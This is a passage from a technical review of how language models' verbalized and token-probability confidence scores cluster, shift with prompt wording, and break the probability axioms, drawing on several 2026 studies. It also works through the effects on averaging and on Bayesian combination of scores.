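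On the standard 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the scores. The last column of the table shows how often answers with the model's most common score were correct, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Most common score (share of answers) | Share of top three scores | Values used | Correct at most common score |
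|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Answers that LLaMA-4-Maverick scored 90 were right as often as answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100, so the ten-point gap did not correspond to any difference in reliability. Even the order of scores can be wrong across models. Taking the maximum requires only an ordinal scale, but all the scores must be on the same one. A system that picked the highest score would prefer an answer that Qwen3-30B scored 100 to one that GPT-5.2 scored 95, although such answers were right 71% and 85% of the time, respectively.

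A model's most common confidence score can also be little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82% of all questions and on 83% of those where it gave its most common score, 100.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports similar clustering in two older models, Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four text classification datasets. When Qwen3-32B judged whether 872 excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative, it used only eight different scores and gave more than half of the excerpts exactly 95. Scores also clustered on a scale from 0 to 9, where most were 8 or 9.

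Clustering limits the choice of thresholds. To reach 97.9% accuracy on the film reviews, a system had to reject the 23.6% of answers with the lowest scores. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a developer who wanted 98% had to discard another sixth of the answers. Clustering can also distort comparisons between readouts. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured average accuracy over all rejection rates, which requires choosing how to fill in accuracy between the available thresholds. For Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps, which match the options a user has.

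Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer scores by using the probabilities of the digits. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88 on average. If the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, it contributes 3.5, for a score of 91.5. This method produced at least 630 different scores on each set of texts, and rejecting 28.1% of the film-review answers was now enough for 98% accuracy. But the new scores were hardly closer to probabilities, since the average gap between score and accuracy across the four sets only fell from 0.235 to 0.234.

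### What happens when the endpoints move

The models in Dai and Wang's experiment did not simply convert their scores to the new scale. Raising the lower endpoint to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made the scores bunch near the top and separate right from wrong answers less well. For Qwen3-30B, the middle 90% of scores then covered only 3.1% of the available range, or just over one point.

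Suppose a model writes 90 whether the scale starts at 0 or at 40. The conversion formula gives 0.90 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The difference comes entirely from the instructions, and it could change the winner of a close weighted vote.

Models still preferred round numbers on irregular scales. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of scores on the 0–100 scale and 71% to 83% on the 0–73 scale, where they are only 15 of the 74 possible values. On the 3–38 scale, some models often gave scores outside the range. For these models, between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3-30B) of scores fell outside it by more than 5% of its width.

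Dai and Wang suggest that the models produce round numbers so often because these are common in training text. They report that LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned multiples of five 92% to 94% of the token probability on the 0–100 scale and 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale. This shows that the bias is present before the software draws a token, but not that the frequency of numbers in the training text caused it. Whatever the cause, the gap between 90 and 95 is often a gap between two habitual answers.

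### How much a 0–20 scale helps

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which the scores separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychological experiments in which people choose between two alternatives and then rate their confidence. In these experiments, d′ measures a person's skill at the choice itself, as the number of standard deviations separating the two kinds of item for that person. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as those observed, so it has the same unit. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means that the ratings use all the information available from the task, and a lower value means that some of it is lost.

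With a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, included, meta-d′ averaged 1.51 on the 0–100 scale and 1.59 on the 0–20 scale, a gain of about 5%. The M-ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The 0–5 scale did worst, with a meta-d′ of 1.34 and an M-ratio of 0.70. The gain from the 0–20 scale is small. If the scores follow the bell curves that the measure assumes, a threshold that lets through 30% of the wrong answers also lets through 84% of the right answers at a meta-d′ of 1.51, and 86% at 1.59. All seven models improved with the 0–20 scale, and in smaller tests the gain in M-ratio was the same at higher temperatures and with two other prompts.

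There are reasons to doubt even this small gain. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues that meta-d′ is well defined only for tasks with two alternatives, but MMLU has four options and GSM8K asks for a number. Dai and Wang also calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how confidence differs between right and wrong answers, so their M-ratio does not compare confidence with a separate measure of skill. In Cacioli's data on four small open models, a ratio calculated this way mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right or among wrong answers.

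Some of Dai and Wang's other figures are also reasons for caution. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 0–100 scale. But if the model gave 68.4% of its answers a score of 100, and those answers were right only slightly more often than the rest, the AUROC could not have been much above 0.6.

The measured improvement in calibration depends heavily on how calibration error is calculated. The usual method sorts scores into bins of equal width and averages the gap between score and accuracy. By this method, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

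A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but it does not make the distances between scores equal. GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 61% of the time on MMLU, although only 5 of the 21 values are multiples of five.

### What clustering does to multiplied odds

Clustering near the top matters most when a system multiplies odds, because small differences between high scores become large differences in odds. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.55 changes an average as much as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, but the first change multiplies the odds by 1.2 and the second by 2.1. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies them by another 5.2.

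Suppose a system multiplies the odds of ten scores, starting from a prior of 0.5. If the model's habitual high score is 90, each score contributes odds of 9. If it is 95, each contributes 19. The ratio between the two results is (19/9)¹⁰, or about 1,760. The mean of the ten scores would differ by only 0.05. In Dai and Wang's data, the habitual 90 of LLaMA-4-Maverick was right 79% of the time and the habitual 95 of GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time. Odds based on those rates would be 3.8 and 5.7, and ten of them would differ by a factor of about 60. Most of the 1,760-fold difference therefore comes from the numbers the models prefer to write. (Whether ten scores should count as independent evidence is a further problem.)

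A score of 100 has infinite odds, so once it enters the product, no other score can change the result except a score of 0, which makes the product undefined. Combining a score of 100 with nine scores of 0.01 would still give a probability of 1. This would happen often with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave a score of 100 to more than two thirds of its answers. Of those answers, 21% were wrong.

Programmers can avoid infinite odds by capping the scores, but the cap determines much of the result. A cap of 0.99 turns a score of 100 into odds of 99, and a cap of 0.999 turns it into odds of 999. With ten such scores, the two caps give results that differ by a factor of about 11 billion. Programmers need data on how often the model is wrong when it writes 100 to choose the cap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in this experiment, those data support odds of about 4.

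### What rank order alone permits

The order of the scores can still be informative when the distances between them are not. Servajean and Servajean's participant is the extreme case, since the ratings of 99% and 100% would sort every answer correctly. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a more modest effect with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose verbalized scores had an average AUROC of 0.69 across the four sets of texts, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

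Several uses of confidence scores need only their order. A system can choose the highest-scored of several answers from one model, as long as the readout and the scale stay the same. It can send the lowest-scored fifth of answers to a human reviewer, or take the median of an odd number of scores. Researchers can also calculate AUROC from the order alone. None of these uses requires a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance of being right.

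Ties limit even these uses. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a score of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, then two answers chosen at random will both have that score about 47% of the time, and their scores can't be used to rank them. The system could still send the lowest-scored fifth to a reviewer, but it could not pick out the best fifth.

Developers can also build a better scale by replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score, but the right replacement depends on the kind of question. In Dai and Wang's data, a score of 90 from LLaMA-4-Maverick would become 0.83 on MMLU, 0.79 on GSM8K and 0.75 on TruthfulQA.

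The order of the scores is sometimes enough to decide a weighted vote. If each vote for A can be paired with a different vote for B that has a higher score, B wins under every rescaling that keeps the order and leaves the scores positive. A developer can check for such a pairing, in either direction, before adding up the scores. In the example where A has one vote at 0.9 and B has two at 0.5, the order does not determine the winner, because B has no vote above 0.9 and A has only one vote to pair with B's two.

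## Whether the same claim gets the same score when asked differently

The second condition for combining scores is that they do not depend on irrelevant wording. Write s(A, E, w) for the score that a system gets for claim A when the model has evidence E and the prompt has wording w. The score is invariant if

s(A, E, w) = s(A, E, w′)

whenever the wordings w and w′ ask about the same claim and supply the same evidence. A probability meets this condition automatically, because P(A | E) depends only on the claim and the evidence. Tests usually allow a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

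A score can change between prompts without being inconsistent if the claim or the evidence also changes. "Is the bridge safe?" and "Is the bridge safe for lorries?" ask about different claims, and a prompt that mentions a recent inspection adds evidence.

### Four sources of change

A score for the same claim can change for four reasons:

1. Random sampling. A model may write 85 in reply to a prompt and 90 the next time.
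2. The wording of the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is Fincher the director of *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing.
3. The wording of the confidence request. A prompt can ask how confident the model is or how probable it is that the answer is correct.
4. The choice of readout. A verbalized score and a token-probability score for the same answer can differ.

Experimenters can separate these sources by changing one at a time. The answer-stability tests in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, include 30 paraphrases of each question, four wordings of the instruction and five sampling settings.

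Averaging repeated replies to one prompt reduces only the error from random sampling. Each score can be modeled as a baseline plus fixed offsets for the question's wording, the confidence request and the readout, plus a random error that differs between replies. Averaging divides the standard deviation of the random error by the square root of the number of replies but leaves the offsets unchanged. If that standard deviation is 0.08 and the wording adds 0.10, averaging 16 replies reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, but the mean still includes the 0.10 offset.

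Reducing the random variation in scores is worthwhile. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that, in systems that check claims against reference documents, scores from several responses consistently did better than scores from one across three model families. But more responses only give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt.

A system can also average the scores from several wordings, which reduces the effect of any one of them. The average still depends on which wordings the developer chose, and the developer can't draw a fair sample because there is no complete list of possible wordings.

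### One answer, scored in three places

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested how much a token-probability score depends on the text before the answer. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B). Each model answered every question in four datasets once, using a prompt that requested a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The software always chose the most likely token instead of sampling at random.

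From then on, the question, the answer, the verbalized score and the label "correct" or "incorrect" stayed fixed, and only the token score could change. The token score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

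Kim and Kang calculated this score with the answer in three contexts. In the first, the prompt was the bare question followed by "Answer:". In the second, the prompt was the question alone, and the model's reply began with "Answer:". In the third, the answer stayed where the model had originally written it, after the full prompt and the word "Guess:". The first two contexts gave similar results. The table compares the bare question with the original prompt, averaged over the 20 combinations.

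| | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token scores | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of verbalized scores | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Calibration error of token scores | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Calibration error of verbalized scores | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Verbalized scores separated right from wrong answers better than token scores did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt, even though the answers and the written numbers were the same. The token scores' average calibration error barely changed, although the scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

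When the token score was taken after the bare question, the two readouts' AUROC differed by 0.145 on average. Taking it after a prompt that asked for confidence changed that gap by 0.189. For calibration error, the gap was 0.304 and the change was 0.287. On each measure, the better readout switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear switches. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about the best readout. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods in total. Nine methods took the probability-based score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did.

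The instruction to give only a short guess caused most of the effect. Adding it to the question raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. The request for a probability raised the mean score further, from 0.663 to 0.732, but barely affected the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably matters because chat models often reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes the single word "Paris" an improbable reply even if the sentence would have named Paris.

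A token probability should change with the prompt, since it is the probability of a piece of text in a particular place. It therefore cannot serve as the probability of a claim until someone has specified the prompt. The change in AUROC also means that the order of the scores changed, not just their scale.

A correction fitted to scores taken after the bare question does not work for scores taken after the original prompt, or vice versa. Kim and Kang fitted curves that converted token scores into observed accuracy, then measured the average squared difference between the converted score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The error was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. When they applied each curve to the other set of scores, the error rose to about 0.32 in both cases, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every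 answer a score of 0.5.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. It was much smaller in a multiple-choice format for every model except Qwen3.5-9B. The bare prompt in that format already told the model to give only a letter, which is probably part of why the effect was smaller.

Verbalized scores also depended on wording. Kim and Kang inserted their own answers after "Guess:" and let the models write only the probability. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form of the answer scored 0.114 higher on average than an accepted alternative. This gap ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B. The standard form scored only 0.074 higher than a plausible wrong answer, and the alternative form scored 0.019 lower than the wrong answer. Averaging repeated replies would not correct this, since the preference for one form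 would affect them all.

### Rewording the instructions

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent confidence scores are when the prompt is reworded. They tested ten scoring methods and eleven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction to answer it in ten ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the prompts that produced equivalent answers. Their robustness measure is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations, so a value of 1 means the scores never changed.

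Verbalized scores had an average standard deviation of 0.014 when the answer instruction changed and 0.087 when the confidence request changed. These correspond to robustness values of 0.986 and 0.913, which are not correlations. GPT-4o's scores varied more than average when the answer instruction changed, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

Wording explains only part of the larger figure for the confidence request. The seven requests included different numerical scales, which Dai and Wang also found to have an effect, and two lists of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". Xia and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers, with the highest counting as 0.95. A model that wrote 1.0 for every numerical request and chose "Almost certain" from both lists would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 because of the conversion.

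The average standard deviation can also be small even when a few scores change a lot. If 2.8% of questions each got a score of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and no other score changed, the average would be 0.014. In one actual case, Mistral Large correctly answered a trivia question with "titanium" under all ten answer instructions, but its verbalized score was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. When Qwen2.5-14B answered a chemistry question by naming the anode, its verbalized score was always 0.95, but P(True) was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five.

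A system that gives every claim a score of 0.8 is perfectly invariant, but its scores are useless. Xia and colleagues therefore measured how much more scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For verbalized scores, this difference was only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the dataset. For P(True), it was larger, at 0.18 to 0.28, but P(True) was less stable under rewording, with average standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07. Verbalized scores may therefore be stable partly because they respond so little to the answer.

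### What a high correlation leaves open

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) includes August 2026 results from a smaller test of two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 factual questions. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With web search on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

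Kale takes these correlations as evidence that the scores are reasonably stable. They show that questions with high scores under one wording tended to have high scores under the other, but a correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. In the example below, a model scores three independent pieces of evidence for one claim, and the second wording adds 0.10 to each score.

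| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First piece of evidence | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second piece of evidence | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Third piece of evidence | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Bayesian updating, prior 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, but both rules reject the claim under the first wording and accept it under the second. A system that only picked the strongest piece of evidence would be unaffected.

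Individual scores can change a lot between wordings even if the average stays the same and the correlation is 0.85. If the scores have the same standard deviation σ under both wordings, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. With r = 0.85 and σ = 0.20, this is 0.11. Kale reports neither the spread of the scores nor the average shift, so the test does not show how much a mean or a product of odds would change.

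A low correlation can be equally misleading. If a model switches at random between scores of 0.90 and 0.95, the correlation will be near zero even though no score moves by more than 0.05. This may partly explain why Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.126 between scores from 0 to 100 and confidence labels for the same questions. The five Qwen2.5 models they tested gave scores of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

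Another part of their experiment shows that clustering is not the whole explanation. The models could answer a question, gaining one point if they were right and losing two if they were wrong, or pass for no points. Answering therefore has a positive expected score when the probability of being right exceeds 2/3. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had written a score of 90 or more. Whatever the correlation, those passes are inconsistent with a 0.9 probability of being right.

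A useful test of invariance would report the average shift in scores between wordings and how much the score for each claim changes, as well as the correlation. A developer could then work out how much the shifts affect the result of a particular aggregation rule.

### Written numbers and token probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Most had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the newest were from the Qwen3 generation. In eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1.

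The two readouts agreed only weakly about individual questions, with an average correlation of 0.135. A system that combines scores for individual claims needs agreement at this level. The correlation was 0.483 when each data point was the average for one combination of model, task and prompt, largely because the data mixed two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions, tended to have higher averages on both readouts than base models, which have only learned to predict text. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

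Instruction tuning made the written scores less accurate without clearly improving their agreement with token probabilities. In matched comparisons, the correlation between the two measures for individual questions was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference just short of statistical significance. But instruction-tuned models had a larger average distance between the two measures (0.271 against 0.241) and a larger calibration error in their written scores (0.287 against 0.191).

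Models whose written scores varied more tended to show a higher correlation between those scores and their token probabilities, although the two also lay further apart on average. If a model writes 9 for nearly every answer, its scores cannot reflect differences in its token probabilities. The correlation fell from 0.340 for Qwen2.5 to 0.218 for the newer Qwen3, and in the 14-billion-parameter base models the standard deviation of the written scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of 10. These are associations, so they do not show that making a model vary its scores more would improve agreement.

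The prompt also changed the relation between the readouts. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks before the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remark before the question | Mean written score (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise of earlier answers | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant statement | 8.65 | 0.18 |

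Criticism raised the scores, although it should have lowered them if the models were treating praise and criticism as evidence of their ability at the task. Irrelevant statements, such as one about square circles running faster than triangles, also raised the average score, which plainly violates invariance. The increase was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly affects a mean. But if a system multiplied the odds from ten scores, moving each score from 0.843 to 0.865 would increase the result about sixfold. Telling the models to make their reported confidence match their token probabilities had no clear effect.

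Asking a model for its confidence can change the probability it assigns to its answer. In base models, the average probability of the chosen option was 0.617 when the prompt did not ask for confidence and 0.569 or 0.596, depending on the prompt, when it did. Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change.

Agreement was better in some tests with free-form answers, where Zhang and colleagues compared written scores with a measure of how much five sampled answers differed in meaning. For ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from about zero to 0.25 on questions about a passage in a conversation.

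### When two readouts disagree

Suppose a system obtains scores of 0.149 and 0.732 for the same claim, the two average token scores that Kim and Kang found. With a prior of 0.5, Bayesian updating treats 0.149 as evidence against the claim, with odds of 0.18, and 0.732 as evidence for it, with odds of 2.7. Probability theory does not allow both numbers to be the probability of the claim on the same evidence. Someone who bought a one-dollar ticket on the claim at 73 cents and sold one at 15 cents would lose 58 cents whether or not the claim was true. The axioms constrain how probabilities relate to one another, and Bayes' rule revises probabilities given new evidence, but neither determines which readout should supply the initial probability.

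The developer therefore needs a reason from outside the formal rules to choose one readout over another. Kim and Kang recommend choosing based on how the score will be used. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, they advise reading the token score after the prompt that produced the answer. Token scores read there also ranked answers best in their tests. This advice does not cover a claim from a newspaper or another model, because the scoring model did not produce it. For such claims, they recommend calibrating the scores on answers from the same source.

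Averaging the two readouts still requires choosing which readouts to include and how to weight them. The equally weighted mean of 0.149 and 0.732 is 0.44, but adding a third readout or changing the weights would give another result. A mean gives the correct probability for alternative cases, like the two Cambridges, but these are two readouts of the same claim.

Bayesian updating can handle disagreement between a verbalized score and a token score if it treats the pair as one observation rather than as two competing probabilities. Suppose a model has given 200 earlier answers a verbalized score near 0.9 and a token score near 0.3, and 120 of them were correct. The estimated probability that the next such answer is correct is 0.60. This method requires many answers already checked for correctness, since dividing each score into ten levels creates 100 possible pairs.

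Without such records, a system can still use the disagreement as a warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model writes a high score but gives its answer a low token probability, the system should flag the answer, abstain or collect more samples. This requires access to token probabilities and a threshold for the gap that suits the model and the prompt.

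## Whether scores on negations, alternatives and conjunctions obey the probability axioms

The third condition for combining scores is coherence, meaning that the scores of related claims obey the axioms of probability. Researchers have tested whether language models meet this condition.

### The axioms and the tests

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. For a finite set of possibilities, they come down to three rules:

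1. No probability is below 0.
2. A claim that must be true has a probability of 1.
3. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

A claim A and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. One of them must be, so

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Likewise, if exactly one of three or more labels applies to a text, their probabilities sum to 1.

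For conjunctions, divide the cases where A is true into those where B is also true and those where it is not:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P(A) equals P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term cannot be negative, so "A and B" is never more probable than A. "A or B" is never less probable than A. Its probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice.

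People often break the conjunction rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that fit the stereotype of a feminist. They thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Anyone who bets at probabilities that violate the axioms risks a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

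### A pull towards the middle

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied tests from psychology to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The models estimated probabilities for 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a randomly selected day in England. Separate prompts covered each event, both together, at least one of the two, and one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of them are

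Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

No model was fully coherent, and the errors followed a pattern also seen in human judgments. Expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like Z₁, averaged near zero. Those with one extra plus term, like Z₃, averaged above zero, and those with two extra plus terms averaged higher still. Errors were smaller in larger models and at a temperature of 0.

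A pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. In the "Bayesian Sampler", a model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a judge has a coherent hidden probability θ but estimates it from a sample of N cases, combined with a prior that favours neither answer. The average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so a hidden probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.14. The hidden probabilities cancel in every expression, but each term also contributes 0.1. In Z₁ these contributions cancel too, whereas in Z₃ one of them is left over and the result is 0.1.

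Such a judge passes the negation test, because 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 sum to 1. But its scores for three exclusive and exhaustive alternatives sum to 1.1, and for ten they sum to 1.8. Passing the negation test also doesn't guarantee that the scores are safe to multiply. The judge reports a hidden probability of 0.95, which has odds of 19, as 0.86, which has odds of about 6.

Zhu and Griffiths also submitted each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The variance of the answers was highest when their mean was near 0.5 and lowest when it was near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this inverted U, since its variance is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.14 when the hidden probability is 0.5 and 0.06 when it is 0.05. A single score in the middle of the scale is therefore less precise than one near the ends. But the curve is weak evidence for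 a hidden sampling process, because any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean close to an endpoint must have a small variance.

In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts give a rival account, in which people reason with coherent probabilities but add random noise. The language models' answers fit both accounts. Noise alone can produce conjunction fallacies. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.30 for A and 0.25 for "A and B", and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. "A and B" will then score higher than A 36% of the time. Averaging 16 scores for each claim reduces this to 8%. A count of violations therefore includes the effects of both systematic error and noise, and it rises when the two underlying probabilities are close together.

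Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found frequent violations of the probability axioms on claims whose truth is unsettled, such as claims about history and science. They compared each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. When they asked directly for a probability and averaged five replies, the scores for a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 59% of pairs for GPT-4o and 94% for Llama 3 8B. Step-by-step reasoning, generated arguments for and against, and token probabilities did not bring this figure below 52.9% for any model. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower score in only 66% of pairs, but that test counted ties as failures, which matters for models that give many claims the same round number.

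### Ten questions about each text

Li and colleagues, whose readouts of Qwen3.8-27B appeared earlier, ran the most detailed test of a recent model. In September 2026 they compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Such models are called typed-decision models because the user declares in advance whether the decision is yes/no or multiple-choice.

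The test used 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One premise was that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and the hypothesis was that routine screening has no impact on prevention. For this pair, 60 of 100 human annotators chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. In the other 60 items, the task was to decide whether passages from a medical paper supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question.

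Each item came with ten questions, sent separately. For each of the three labels, one question asked whether it applied, one whether it did not, and one whether one of the other two did. The tenth asked which label applied. Every question repeated the definitions and stated that exactly one label was correct, so the relations between the answers did not depend on unstated assumptions.

The table gives results for the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation and for the three single-label statements. The last figure in the final column follows from the average score for those statements.

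| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of negation pairs from a sum of 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean sum of negation pairs | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from a sum of 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" favoured for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" favoured for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Mean sum of three alternatives | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

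Jev had the lowest average error on negations, but Qwen's verbalized scores had fewer errors above 0.1. Qwen's scores broke the rule less often, but by more when they did. This is partly because the scores were coarse. 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95, and when a statement gets one of these and its negation gets the other, the two sum to exactly 1.

Good results on negations did not carry over to three alternatives. Jev's scores for the three labels summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token scores summed to less than 1 on 132 items. Human judges tend to resemble Jev here, with scores for a claim and its negation that sum to about 1 and scores for three or more alternatives that sum to more. (Dempster-Shafer theory permits sums other than 1, under conditions of its own.)

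Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so coherent scores must average 1/3 for statements that assign a label and 2/3 for statements that rule one out. Comparing the actual averages with these values can show which kind of statement causes the errors.

| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
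| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | (not tested) |

Scores from Qwen's first-token readout were too low for every kind of statement, especially those that rule out a label. Such statements are true two-thirds of the time, yet their average score was below 0.5. The word "not" is not the main cause, because the error was larger when the question named the two remaining labels instead. Qwen's verbalized scores were too high, mostly on the negated statements.

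Jev's main error was scoring the single-label statements too high. A shift towards 0.5 explains part of this. If a linear shift raised an average of 0.333 to 0.380, it would lower an average of 0.667 to 0.620, close to the 0.624 that Jev gave to "Y or Z". But Jev gave 0.674 to "not X", which describes the same outcome, so some of its incoherence depends on the wording.

### Noise, confidence and double negatives

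Random variation could make a coherent system look incoherent, so Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice. Its two answers differed by 0.012 on average. The researchers calculated that, with this much noise, a coherent system's scores would miss a sum of 1 by about 0.013. Jev's error was 0.064, about five times as large, and averaging its two answers reduced it only to 0.063.

Differences in confidence could distort the comparison between systems. A system that gives 0.02 to a claim and 0.97 to its negation has less room for small errors than one that stays near the middle of the scale. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token readout scored the original statement within 0.10 of each other. Jev's error fell to 0.028 and Qwen's to 0.257, so the gap between them stayed the same.

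Jev's errors were much smaller when its score for the original statement was confident, while Qwen's were only slightly smaller. When the score was within 0.2 of 0.5, the average error was 0.142 for Jev and 0.296 for Qwen's first-token scores. When the score was at least 0.4 away from 0.5, the errors were 0.018 and 0.272. Qwen was often confident that a label did not apply and still gave a low score to the statement that it did not apply. A developer who trusted only confident scores would avoid most of Jev's errors but few of Qwen's.

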